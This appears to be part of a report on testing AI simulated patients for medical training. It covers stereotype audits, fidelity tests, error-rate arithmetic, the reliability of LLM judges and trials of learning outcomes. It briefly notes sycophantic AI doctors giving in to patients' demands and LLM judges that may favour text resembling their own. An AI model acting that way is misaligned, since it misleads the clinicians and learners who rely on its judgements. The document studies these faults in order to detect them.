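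A model that chooses a skewed mix of patients may still portray different groups similarly in conversation. *Combating gender bias in generative large language models*, a 2025 conference abstract from St Andrews, tested GPT-4 as a simulated patient. The balance of men and women was wrong in most scenarios, but the histories they gave didn't differ significantly by gender. The abstract doesn't give the number of conversations, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

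### Two biases that cancel out

The clearest evidence about behaviour comes from HIV prevention. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people take to avoid catching HIV, and clinicians decide who needs it by asking about sex and drug use. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a September 2026 preprint that audited AI patients in these interviews, but doesn't name the model.

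The researchers tested all 216 combinations of six demographic factors, running 20 conversations with fixed questions for each, or 4,320 in total. Twenty per combination is few, but each factor must have two or three levels to produce 216 combinations, so every group defined by a single factor still appeared in at least 1,440 conversations.

The written cases tied behaviour closely to sexual orientation. Anal sex appeared in 100% of gay men's cases, 83% of bisexual men's and 3% of heterosexual men's. A learner who practises on these patients will hardly ever meet a gay man at low risk or a heterosexual man who needs PrEP, and could do well by asking only about orientation. Together, the six factors explained 32% of the variation in the patients' overall sexual risk.

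Among the simulated patients, education explained 59% of the variation in socioeconomic status. Education and income go together in real life too, so this result is hard to interpret without a real-world figure to compare it with.

The audit also tested whether demographics predicted what the model improvised during the conversation. They predicted its answers to five of nine questions when it played cases it had written, and to two when it played control cases, which presumably kept the patient's behaviour constant. Holding the case constant therefore seems to remove much of the bias. The remaining two results could be partly chance. If the researchers tested nine independent questions at the usual 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, they would get two or more false positives about 7% of the time.

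The case files and the conversations need separate checks because their biases can cancel out. According to Yesil, the model wrote women as heavier drinkers than men in the case files, then played them as lighter drinkers in conversation, so the final transcripts showed neither bias. The invented counts below show how this can happen with 100 women and 100 men at each stage.

| What the auditor counts | Women | Men | Women minus men |
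|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases that include heavy drinking | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | +30 points |
| Patients who admit it when every case file includes heavy drinking | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | −50 points |
| Patients who admit it when the model plays the cases it wrote | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 |

In the last row, all 30 men with heavy drinking in their case files admit it, but only 30 of the 60 women do. The other 30 women deny it. An auditor who reads only the final conversations would miss these denials, find heavy drinking in 30% of both groups, and conclude that the system is fair. A learner who asked these women about alcohol and recorded their denials could lose marks, a problem that none of the men would cause.

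### Believable patients who don't add up to a real population

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) measured the gap between single cases and whole groups in mental health. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, filled in questionnaires as people from 120 demographic groups, producing 28,800 sets of answers. One was the PHQ-8, which scores depression from 0 to 24. A score of 10 is the usual point for considering treatment.

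The patients were plausible as individuals. Depression normally involves low mood or loss of interest, and only 2.68% of patients with raised scores had neither, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. But far too many of them were ill. About 18% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of American adults. None of the 14,400 simulated people in the main comparison scored 20 or above, which indicates severe depression, whereas about one adult in 170 does.

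The models exaggerated some differences between groups and shrank or reversed others. Americans on low incomes score about 2 points higher than those on high incomes, but the models widened this gap to 4.75 points. Black Americans score 0.33 points higher than white Americans, but two of the models showed a gap of about 0.2 and the other two reversed it. Checking only for exaggerated differences would miss the second kind of error.

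A school can't correct this by subtracting a fixed number for each group, because the groups also differed in which symptoms occurred together. The models only answered questionnaires, so the results show what they associate with each group but not how an AI patient would talk to a learner.

A simulated patient can also misrepresent how well some groups understand medical information. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, asked 99 people recruited online to read hospital discharge summaries and answer questions about them. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then answered as people with the same backgrounds. On factual questions, every model's most common answers were closer to those of college graduates than to those of people with less education. This would be a serious fault in a simulated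 patient, since people with less education probably gain most from a clearer explanation.

But the difference was only 0.03 to 0.19 steps on the answer scale. When Ma and colleagues compared the full range of answers, two of the four models matched the less educated group slightly better. The choice of model mattered more on questions about how clear or difficult the text felt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were 1.63 steps away from the less educated readers' most common answers and 0.75 steps away from the graduates', while GPT-5.2 matched the less educated readers slightly better. All four models chose "I don't know" or "Not provided" less often than people did. This fault may matter more than the small gap between groups, because a learner practising plain explanations needs a patient who sometimes doesn't understand.

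### How to run the check

An auditor can test for stereotypes by changing who the patient is and nothing else:

1. Write into the case file every behaviour that affects the diagnosis or the marking, such as smoking, drinking, sexual history and whether the patient takes her tablets. If a field is blank, the model may fill it with a guess based on the patient's group.
2. Copy the file and change one attribute, such as sex, along with the name and pronouns. Leave everything else word for word the same.
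3. Put the same questions to each version many times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Count how often each version reports each behaviour, and compare the rates.
5. If a model also writes the cases, have it write many for each group and count the behaviours before anyone interviews the patients. Then count again in conversations based on those cases.

Researchers already use this approach on models that act as clinicians. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit that gave ChatGPT the same 100 HIV consultations four times, changing only race or ethnicity. In another audit, adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of the answers that six models gave to medical exam questions.

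Repetition matters because the answers vary anyway. When Keough's models answered the same prompt twice, about a third of the simulated patients moved to a different category of severity. With n conversations in each of two groups, a rough guide to how large a gap chance alone can produce is:

- chance gap = √(2 ÷ n)

With 100 conversations per group, the margin of error for the gap between groups is 14 percentage points, so the 30-point gap in the written drinking cases is convincing. With 20 per group, the margin is 32 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. An auditor who compares six attributes on nine questions makes 54 comparisons and should expect about three false alarms at the 5% level, even if there are no real differences. The simplest precaution is to repeat any surprising comparison with new conversations.

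Changing one attribute at a time shows which attribute caused a difference, but it can miss effects that appear only when attributes are combined. In Keough's study, the gap between cisgender and transgender people depended on income, and adding up the separate effects of each attribute gave the wrong score for many groups. A school could also test a few combinations that it expects to matter, such as older women on low incomes.

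If the check finds a bias in who appears, it is safer to choose the patients' demographics outside the model than to ask the model to follow real disease rates. Docking and colleagues suggest asking for real rates, or giving the model its earlier cases so that it can vary the next one, but they tested neither. Keough's prompt told the models to rely on the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group, and the results were still wrong. Ordinary software can instead draw the patient's age, sex and ethnicity from a table, and the case author can write the clinical facts before assigning them to a patient. A clinician then needs to catch only the combinations that don't work, such as a pregnant woman of 70.

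### Where diseases really do differ between groups

Someone might object that much of this is medically accurate. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black Americans, and students would learn something false from a patient collection that didn't reflect this.

The objection is right about rates, but a collection of patients can go well beyond them. As an invented example, suppose a school has 100 patients with a cough, ten of whom have sarcoidosis. Nine of the other 90 are Black. Suppose also that 40% of real sarcoidosis patients are Black. The table shows what a learner could infer from race alone.

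| Collection | Black patients who have sarcoidosis | Other patients who have sarcoidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic: 4 of the 10 are Black | 4 of 13 (31%) | 6 of 87 (7%) |
| Stereotyped: 9 of the 10 are Black | 9 of 18 (50%) | 1 of 82 (1%) |

In the realistic collection, race is a modest clue, as it is in a clinic, and the learner still has to ask about other symptoms. In the stereotyped collection, a learner who guesses sarcoidosis for every Black patient is right half the time. A learner who never considers it for anyone else is wrong only once in 82 patients, but will miss the disease in real patients who aren't Black.

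A group's higher risk of a condition can also lead a model to discount what the patient reports. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models identical symptoms, including a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the patient's age and gender. Both the diagnosis and the urgency of the advice depended on gender. These symptoms can come from a brain tumour or from a pressure disorder that mostly affects young women. Considering the pressure disorder in a young woman is reasonable, but she still needs urgent tests for a tumour.

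Real rates are therefore a guide for the whole collection, while each case file should contain enough symptoms and history for a learner to reach the diagnosis without relying on the patient's group. For some groups, an auditor has no real rates to compare with. Keough found no national depression figures for transgender adults, for example, so simulated transgender patients can be compared only with other simulated groups.

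Teachers may also have good reasons to depart from real rates. A school with six cough cases can't match those rates, and it may want a white patient with sarcoidosis because learners wouldn't expect one. In a PrEP exercise, the teacher can write one sexual history and give it to both a gay man and a heterosexual man. Apart from the sex of their partners, the two patients should give the same answers, and learners should ask both the same questions.

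## Testing an AI patient before learners use it

A bias audit compares many AI patients, so it can easily miss a fault in one of them. Each patient therefore needs its own test, run by people who have read the case file and are trying to make the patient fail.

### Six tests, in order

The quickest tests come first, so the author can fix basic faults before anyone spends time on long interviews. The patient in the table is the grocery worker.

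| Test | What to do | Failure it exposes | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine questions | Ask 20 to 30 standard history questions, each in three wordings | Contradictions, including denials of facts in the file | Every fact that affects the diagnosis or the learner's mark is right in every wording |
| 2. Questions outside the file | Ask about ten things the file doesn't cover | Unsupported additions | She follows the author's rule for gaps, and nothing she invents changes the likely diagnosis |
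| 3. Clumsy or hostile questions | Use jargon, leading questions and rudeness | Over-compliance | She asks what the jargon means, corrects false suggestions and keeps to her disclosure rules |
| 4. Long conversation | Continue for half as long again as the longest interview expected | Persona drift, self-contradiction, acting as the doctor | Her late answers match her early ones unless a rule allows the change |
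| 5. Repeated runs | Repeat tests 1 to 4 in at least five new conversations | Rare errors, and differences between the patients that two learners meet | The clinical facts are the same in every run, even if the wording varies |
| 6. Retest | Repeat everything when the model, prompt, case file or settings change | Faults that the change introduced | No test goes worse than it did before |

The routine questions need several wordings because an AI patient can have a fact available and still fail to give it when the question is worded differently. The developers of AIPatient, the system that looks up facts in a graph, wrote 524 questions and paraphrased each one three times. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* reports that rewording significantly affected accuracy on questions about medical history, but not overall.

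Testers are usually clinicians, who interview too well to reveal when a patient is too compliant. Cook and colleagues avoided this by having physicians play a resident, an average student and a poor student. On a six-point scale, the patients' overall authenticity was 0.69 points lower with the poor student than with the resident. Raters found the patient overly agreeable in 31% of all 180 ratings, too easily convinced in 19%, and untroubled by jargon or badly worded questions in 18%. Part of the authenticity gap may come from the physicians' acting, since raters also called the clinician's side unrealistic in 16% of ratings.

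The same study suggests why short tests aren't enough. Its cough interviews averaged 37 turns and its diabetes interviews 14. Raters noticed the patient switching to the doctor's role in six of 90 ratings of the cough interviews and none of the diabetes ones. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause. Cook and colleagues found long transcripts hard to rate when only a small part was faulty, and suggest splitting them up. Splitting makes a brief lapse easier to see but hides contradictions between the pieces, so a tester should also repeat a few opening questions at the end of the interview and compare the answers.

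For the fifth test, five runs per case is a reasonable minimum. Jang and colleagues ran each of their 320 discharge cases five times.

### Why a better model still needs a retest

Switching to a newer model can make an AI patient less accurate. With all of AIPatient's agents in place, GPT-4 Turbo answered 94.15% of questions correctly, while the newer GPT-4o answered 89.02%. On family and social history, accuracy was 85.56% with GPT-4 Turbo and 64.86% with GPT-4o. These percentages can't come from the same number of questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a school that upgraded without testing wouldn't have known to check for one.

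Changing the model can also make a case easier or harder without introducing factual errors. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same patient profiles with two models in *DIPSY*, a framework for testing AI doctors in psychiatric interviews. GPT-5.4, as the doctor, took an average of 15.1 turns to reach a diagnosis when GPT-5.6 Terra played the patients and 10.6 when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. If an exam station switched models in this way, students who took it before and after the switch would face cases of different difficulty.

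Schools can't always keep the old model. The AIPatient team had to drop Claude 3 Sonnet from its comparison because the model had been deprecated. It is therefore worth saving the test questions, expected answers and old transcripts, and choosing a dated version of the model where the provider offers one.

### How many clean replies are enough

A low error rate per reply can still spoil many interviews. If each reply has the same chance p of containing an error, and errors are independent, then for an interview of n replies:

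- chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Replies with an error | 30-reply interviews with at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.17% | 5% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 1.28% | 32% |
| 4.72% | 77% |

The last two rows use the rates of misleading replies from the dental patients described earlier, with five agents and with one model. The rate with five agents is nearly three-quarters lower, but about a third of interviews still contain a misleading reply.

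Finding no errors at all is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a tester reads 300 replies, or ten full interviews, and every one is clean. If the true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is:

- highest error rate still plausible after n clean replies = 3 ÷ n

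If 1% of replies had an error, about one interview in four would contain at least one. To show that no more than 5% of interviews contain an error, the tester would need around 1,750 error-free replies, or nearly 60 interviews.

Errors aren't independent, because a model tends to build on its own earlier inventions. If they cluster, fewer interviews go wrong than the table shows, but those that do contain more errors. The tester can avoid this problem by counting faulty interviews instead of faulty replies. The same approximation then gives 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, for 60 clean interviews. The interviews should cover different questions and interviewing styles, because repeating one easy script 60 times is a poor test of how the model handles other interviews.

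Few teachers can read 60 interviews for one case. Ten are probably enough for practice sessions where a teacher reviews the transcript with the learner. An examination needs more, because an error there can lower a learner's mark without anyone noticing.

### Errors that change the diagnosis

These calculations treat all errors alike, but most do no harm. For example, when a patient said his pain had eased, PatientSim's fact check counted this as contradicting his record. As with the invented lisinopril date, the more important question is whether an error would lead a careful learner to a different conclusion.

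Jang and colleagues use a two-part check that a school can adapt. For each claim an AI educator makes about a patient's discharge plan, their judge decides whether the hospital note supports it and, separately, whether it is clinically appropriate, questionable or harmful. To test an AI patient, a school can change the second question to whether the statement changes the likely diagnosis. In the invented examples below, the grocery worker is 62 and started lisinopril six years ago, according to her file.

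| Reply | Compared with the case file | Changes the likely diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| "My husband drives a bus." | Adds a detail | No |
| "I'm 61." | Contradicts it | No |
| "I've lost a lot of weight lately." | Adds a detail | Yes, cancer becomes more likely |
| "I only started the blood pressure pill three months ago." | Contradicts it | Yes, a drug side effect becomes more likely |

Suppose one version of the patient makes twelve harmless errors in 300 replies, like those in the first two rows, and another makes two errors that change the diagnosis, like those in the last two rows. The first version is better, despite making more errors. A sensible pass mark allows a few harmless errors and none that change the diagnosis.

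The tester should also count errors that affect the learner's mark or a treatment decision. If the patient denies a penicillin allergy in her file, the diagnosis may not change, but a learner who prescribes penicillin will appear to have made a dangerous mistake. A clinician has to decide which errors count, at least among those that an automatic check has flagged.

### Where LLM judges and clinicians differ

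LLM judges make large tests affordable. In Cook and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo rated all 60 conversations for $1.22 per run. Three physicians rated the same conversations without knowing which version of the patient they were reading.

| Average rating, out of 6 (published April 2025) | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is humanlike | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Patient's replies are relevant | 4.9 | 5.8 |
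| Dialogue is authentic overall | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Quality of feedback to the clinician | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The judge agreed with the physicians about the feedback but rated the patient much higher than they did. Within a run, it tended to give every conversation a similar rating, and the general level shifted from one run to the next. A school that scores the old patient in March and the new one in April may therefore be measuring a shift in the judge's ratings rather than a difference between the patients, so it should score both versions again in the same run.

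A newer comparison shows that LLM judges can also be too harsh. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?*, built a patient for nursing students that decides when to ask the nurse a question. Forty students each interviewed a patient, and three of eight nursing experts rated each interview. Four LLM judges rated the same interviews. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the judge ranked the interviews in the same order as the experts, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated.

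| Rater (November 2026) | Average overall quality, out of 5 | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing experts | 4.042 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.325 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.350 | 0.633 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.425 | 0.625 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.175 | 0.793 |

If the pass mark were 4, this patient would pass on the ratings of the experts and three of the judges but fail on Claude's. Yet Claude's ranking of the interviews was the closest to the experts', on this measure and on all five others. Its average error in overall quality, 0.867, equals the gap between its average rating and the experts', so it never rated an interview above the experts' average for that interview. A judge that is consistently harsh is useful for deciding which of two versions of a patient is better. Before using it for a pass mark, a school would need clinicians to rate a sample, to find out how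 much to add to the judge's scores.

LLM judges do best on clear yes-or-no decisions. *SycoEval-EM (2026)* tested whether AI doctors give in to patients' demands. A panel of three LLM judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians about which doctors had given in. But one physician found that the doctor had avoided the issue in 5% of the 95 conversations, and the other found this in 11%, while the panel never used that label. A judge with the same weakness could miss an AI patient dodging a question. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little. It recommends checking a judge separately on every criterion.

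Human raters also disagree with one another, so the fairest standard for an LLM judge is how well they agree among themselves. In *Beyond Prompt*, which simulates patients with cognitive impairments, human raters' agreement with one another on whether the patient showed the intended deficit was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the LLM judge was 0.67.

### High agreement that proves little

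PatientSim's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched Kyung and colleagues' labels 98% of the time when separating agreement from contradiction. But if only about 2% of their hand-labelled sample were contradictions, as in the main results, a judge that never reported a contradiction would also have been about 98% accurate. The paper doesn't give the more important figure, the share of contradictions the judge catches.

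A school can measure this share itself by writing one contradiction into each of 20 clean transcripts, mixing them with untouched transcripts, and counting how many of the contradictions the judge finds. The untouched transcripts show how often the judge raises false alarms. If the judge finds all 20 contradictions, it could still be missing up to about 15% of contradictions in general, by the same approximation as before.

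Agreement statistics can mislead in a similar way. When Gemini and the doctors rated PatientSim's realism, their agreement was 0.32 on a measure that credits only identical ratings and 0.88 on one that also credits near misses. Shin and colleagues report near-miss agreement of at least 0.97 between three psychologists and Claude Sonnet 5, although the psychologists and the model gave identical ratings in only 74% to 87% of cases. When nearly all the ratings are 4 or 5 out of 5, raters will almost always be within a point of each other, so near-miss agreement will be high.

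### Why a judge may be too lenient

A model used as a judge may favour text like its own. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons (2026)* notes that earlier research found this bias, along with preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. A judge from the same model family as the patient has probably learned similar patterns in how patients talk and which symptoms go together. If the patient model invents weight loss because the simulated patient smokes, a related judge may rate the detail as realistic for the same reason.

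The size of the effect for AI patients remains unclear. In Cook and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo played 48 of the 60 patients it judged, which might explain its generous ratings, but it didn't overrate the feedback that GPT models had written. In the nursing study, the patient ran on an OpenAI model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest marks on four of the six criteria, and Gemini gave the highest on the other two, including overall quality. In PatientSim, Gemini was one of the eight models it judged, and it ranked itself fourth for playing personas. Using another company's model as the judge is a simple precaution, but it doesn't guarantee strict scores. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't play the patients in Shin and colleagues' study, yet its scores were slightly more generous than the psychologists' on all three measures.

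A judge that has read the persona description may also be lenient. If the description says "distrustful", the judge can count one mild question as evidence of distrust. Gemini and PatientSim's doctors had all read the description, so they may have agreed partly because they were looking for the traits it described.

Cook and colleagues had physicians infer the patient's preferences from the dialogue alone. With GPT-4 Turbo, the physicians recognised a patient who worried about cost in 47 of 48 ratings, but recognised a patient who wanted to avoid tests and new medicines in only 20 of 48. In another 27 of those 48, they saw no preference either way. A rater who had read the patient's instructions might well have missed this problem.

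The judge should therefore work in two passes. In the first, it reads only the conversation and picks the persona from a list. In the second, it gets the case file and checks the facts against it.

### A rating form and a collection of cases

Schools that train people for mental-health work don't have to invent their own rating form. Iranian researchers and psychology experts developed the Mental Health Simulated Patient Quality Form for *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (October 2026), which prints it in full. Eight items, each rated from 1 to 5, cover:

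- fidelity to the source case
- clinical coherence and timing of symptoms
- coherence of the character
- patient-like language
- emotion and behaviour
- disclosure, uncertainty and insight
- responsiveness to the interviewer
- cultural and social authenticity

The main score is the average of these eight items, leaving out any that the rater couldn't judge. A ninth item, overall authenticity, is not included in the average. The rater also marks five yes-or-no flags: contradiction of the case, new and clinically important information, oversharing or too much insight, artificial or clinician-like speech, and stereotyped portrayal.

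The flags are the most useful part, because a good average can hide a serious error. In the study's comparison of raw and structured cases, raters flagged at least one fault in 16 of 30 raw-text interviews and in 4 of 30 structured ones. The number of interviews with unsupported clinical facts fell only from two to one, and even if raters had found none in 30, the true rate could still have been about 10%.

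As in the study, raters should interview the patient and write down their diagnosis before they read the source case and rate how faithful the patient was to it. The rating form hasn't been psychometrically validated, which would show whether it measures quality reliably. Only one expert rated each interview in the study, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. A school should have two people rate the same few interviews before relying on the scores.

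*Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedSP1000, a set of cases built from peer-reviewed teaching materials that a school can use for testing. It has 1,638 cases in 17 specialties and 24,602 scoring items, about 15 per case. Software divided each case into an opening scenario, a patient script, material on examinations and tests, and a scoring rubric, which keeps the answers out of the patient's prompt. Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the cases and corrected the errors they found, so those 100 are the best place to start.

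The rubrics are designed to score the clinician, but a tester can also use them to find faults in the AI patient. The tester asks every question needed to earn the history-taking points. If the patient denies or never reveals a fact needed for a point, the patient or the script needs fixing. An AI interviewer can't replace this tester without supervision. The best one in the study, GPT-5.5, completed only 60.4% of the items, so someone has to check whether it asked the relevant question before attributing a missed item to the patient.

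### What a "human or AI?" test measures

In a "human or AI?" test, people read or hold a conversation and guess whether a person or a model wrote the patient's lines. It measures whether those particular judges can recognize the model by its style. The psychology students in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* correctly identified 42% of the GPT-4o dialogues overall, and the paper counts anything below half as a pass. By that rule, the patient would do even better with judges who answered "human" every time, because they would identify none of the GPT-4o dialogues. Across both human and GPT-4o dialogues, the students were right 55% of the time without a hint, which is close to guessing, and 68% with one.

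The same patient shows why a pass is not evidence of accuracy. Two experts reviewed 1,094 of its turns and found false, invented or misleading information in 2.8%. At that rate, about 57% of 30-reply interviews would contain at least one such reply. The students had no case file, so they could not recognize a fluent invention.

Comparing the AI patient with a person has similar limits. The AIPatient team had 20 medical students interview both the system and human volunteers by text, without being told which was which. The students rated the system's emotional realism at 4.37 out of 5 and the volunteers' at 3.74. The volunteers had some training but no medical background, and the students could not hear their voices or see their faces, which are a human performer's main advantages.

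Having raters guess whether a patient is human or AI doesn't measure teaching value, because nobody in the test has to learn anything. A chatty patient who tells her whole history in her first answer could easily pass for human and leave the learner with nothing to ask. Raters would do better to check the patient's replies against the case file, looking for any that would mislead a learner.

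## Teaching with AI patients and what the trials show

To find out whether AI patients teach anything, researchers have to let some learners practise with them, give others a different kind of practice or none, and then compare the groups. They can compare four outcomes: whether learners liked the practice, how confident they feel, how well they do in an exam, and how they behave with real patients. Many studies have measured the first three, but few have measured behaviour with real patients, which is what the training is meant to improve.

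### Satisfaction and confidence

Learners generally like AI patients, though often less than human ones. In the largest comparison, *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025), 378 students at two British medical schools took part in a crossover trial, trying both methods in random order. They rated a session with a talking AI patient 8.09 out of 10 and a session with an actor 9.21. Their ratings of their own communication skills rose by 1.14 points after the AI session and 1.50 after the actor session.

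Each student did six compulsory consultations in the AI session but only one with the actor, watching classmates do the rest. But the actor session also had a tutor and group feedback, so the difference doesn't come from the patient alone. The AI session cost £33.48 per student and the actor session £61.75.

Students can perform worse with an AI patient even when they are just as satisfied with it. At Chiba University Hospital, Yanagita (2026) had 48 students interview patients with depression and appendicitis, once by typing to GPT-4o and once with a physician playing the patient. The students were about equally satisfied with both, felt the same rapport, and thought they had engaged more actively with the AI. Yet two specialists gave their interviews an average score of 23.9 with the physician and 22.7 with the AI. Typing may explain the gap, because it can't convey a nod or a change of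 tone. The specialists could also probably tell a chat log from a video, which may have affected their scores. The trial scored the practice interviews themselves, so it doesn't show which patient taught the students more.

Measuring confidence has similar problems. In a pilot at the University of Foggia, Merla (2026) randomly assigned 56 students to 20 hours of communication training, either with a ChatGPT patient in voice mode or through role-play with people. The AI group reported much more confidence in their communication than the role-play group, by 1.18 standard deviations, but no less apprehension about communicating. The students filled in the questionnaires only once, a week after the training, so nobody knows how confident either group was beforehand. A patient who is easy to talk to could also raise students' confidence without making them better at interviewing.

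Feeling prepared may still have practical value. Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance*, found that students who had trained with a GPT-4 patient felt readier for their exam and less stressed, though only about 60% of students answered the survey. One of the 125 students in the GPT-4 group missed the exam (0.8%), compared with six of the 122 in the other group (4.9%). With so few absences, chance may have contributed to the difference.

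### Exam performance

In five studies, human examiners scored the learners at the end. Lavigne and colleagues compared AI practice with standard training. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) added the St Andrews platform, SimPatient, to normal teaching for three months (*Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*). He, Chen and colleagues (2026) also added AI practice to normal teaching, but only for students who volunteered (*Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking*).

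The other two studies compared AI patients with human ones. Dang, Luong and colleagues (2026) ran their study in Vietnam and reported it in *Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students*. *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* describes a Chinese trial that scored students on SEGUE, a 25-item communication checklist.

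| Study | Learners | AI patient | Compared with | Score, AI group | Score, other group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavigne and colleagues | 247, randomized | GPT-4 | Standard training | 11.4 (median) | 10.7 (median) | Yes |
| SEGUE trial | 82, randomized | DeepSeek R1 | Human patients | 18.53 of 25 | 17.33 of 25 | Yes |
| Dang and colleagues | 67, in four randomized classes | Geeky Medics platform | Human patients | 6.5 of 10 | 6.3 of 10 | No |
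| Wang and colleagues | 50, randomized | GPT-4o mini | Normal teaching only | Gain of 10.96 points | Gain of 6.11 points | No |
| He and colleagues | 80 in matched pairs, not randomized | DoctorU platform | Normal teaching only | 87.71 of 100 | 83.74 of 100 | Yes |

Lavigne and colleagues ran the largest of these trials and found a small gain, with a plausible range of 0 to 1.2 points. Their platform also marked the students' practice, so the benefit may have come as much from the marking as from the AI patient.

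This problem is more serious in the SEGUE trial. After each practice interview, students with AI patients got a report with suggestions for individual checklist items, while students with human patients got no feedback. A Swedish study, *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, suggests how much feedback can matter. All 115 students interviewed the same simulated patients, but only some received AI feedback afterwards. Of those who did, 96.7% passed the assessment, compared with 79.6% of the others. Students were assigned to feedback by hospital site, not at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

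Students with AI patients in the SEGUE trial also did slightly more practice interviews, averaging 4.10 against 3.79. The paper is inconsistent about whether this explains their higher scores. In one passage, the advantage remains after adjusting for the number of interviews, but in another it disappears. The paper's discussion relies on the second result.

The main doubt about the study by He and colleagues is that the volunteers may have been keener than other students. The researchers matched each volunteer with a non-volunteer on sex, course, earlier test score and exam case, but they couldn't match on motivation. They calculated that a hidden trait that multiplied a student's odds of volunteering by just 1.21 could account for the result. They point out that the gap grew to 5.27 points when the AI group included nine volunteers who had hardly practised. However, once they allowed for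 earlier test scores, students who practised longer did no better in the exam, which is odd if the practice caused the improvement.

The trial by Wang and colleagues found no significant benefit, but it was too small to find a moderate one. A common rule of thumb gives the size a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations:

- learners needed in each group = 16 ÷ d²

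The difference in the study by He and colleagues was about half a standard deviation. A trial would need 64 learners per group to detect a difference of that size, and Wang and colleagues had 22 and 28. Their result is compatible with anything from a loss of 13.6 points to an extra gain of 22.4. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the main comparison includes 13 students who didn't complete the study. Wang and colleagues suspect that their patient was too easy because it gave few emotional cues and its story had no unexpected turns.

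Dang and colleagues randomized only four classes, so one good teacher could have shifted the result. They registered the trial after it had finished, and they had already seen the main results when they decided to test whether the two methods were equivalent.

AI patients may have a clearer advantage over cases on paper. In *Knowledge Acquisition, Case Discussion, and Engagement in Health Professional Students*, Borckardt, Henninger-Borckardt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to read three pain cases or to interview GPT-4o patients based on the same cases. The interview group answered 79% of questions about the cases correctly, compared with 64% for the reading group, and gained more on a general knowledge test. Of the 74 students who enrolled, 16 dropped out, all before reaching the cases, so the format can't have caused them to leave. The trial doesn't show whether a language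 model is necessary, since any interactive case might have worked as well. Two of the researchers founded the company that sells the software.

### Behaviour with real patients

None of these trials followed learners into a clinic. The closest they came was an exam station with a person playing the patient, where students know they are being scored.

Recent reviews report the same gap. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, found no study that followed learners from AI practice to real patients. *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development in healthcare professions education*, a review of attitudes and emotional skills across the health professions, found only limited evidence of lasting changes in behaviour or of effects on real care.

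*AI-Powered Simulation for Nursing Education* describes a rare exception, a 2020 study from Singapore in which nursing students practised with a computer patient before their placements. Researchers then interviewed the clinical teachers who had watched the students work. The study included only six teachers, had no comparison group, and used software older than today's language models.

In *Influence of using simulated or real patients on undergraduate medical students*, 146 students practised with either a simulated patient or a real one, and the two groups did about equally well in an exam 5 to 12 weeks later. Practice therefore doesn't need a real patient to prepare students for an exam. This offers some indirect reassurance about AI patients, but people played the simulated patients in this study, and the outcome was again an exam result.

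A school would need little new equipment to test whether skills transfer to real patients. It could randomize students before a placement, then ask supervisors who don't know which group each student was in to score a few real consultations. The patients in those consultations could say whether they felt the student had listened.

### Whether unrealistic patients teach bad habits

They could, but nobody has shown whether they do. The table shows three ways it might happen, using the grocery worker as an example.

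| Habit | How an AI patient could teach it | What could go wrong in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping empathy | She describes her fear of cancer however coldly the learner behaves | A real patient keeps the fear to herself |
| Trusting the first answer | She always gives a complete, accurate answer the first time | A patient says "I've cut down", and the learner never asks how many cigarettes she still smokes |
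| Learning false disease patterns | Every patient with lung cancer has lost weight and coughs up blood | The learner dismisses cancer in a smoker who has neither symptom |

Over-compliant patients encourage the first two habits, and invented textbook symptoms encourage the third. In each case the learner is responding sensibly to the practice patients.

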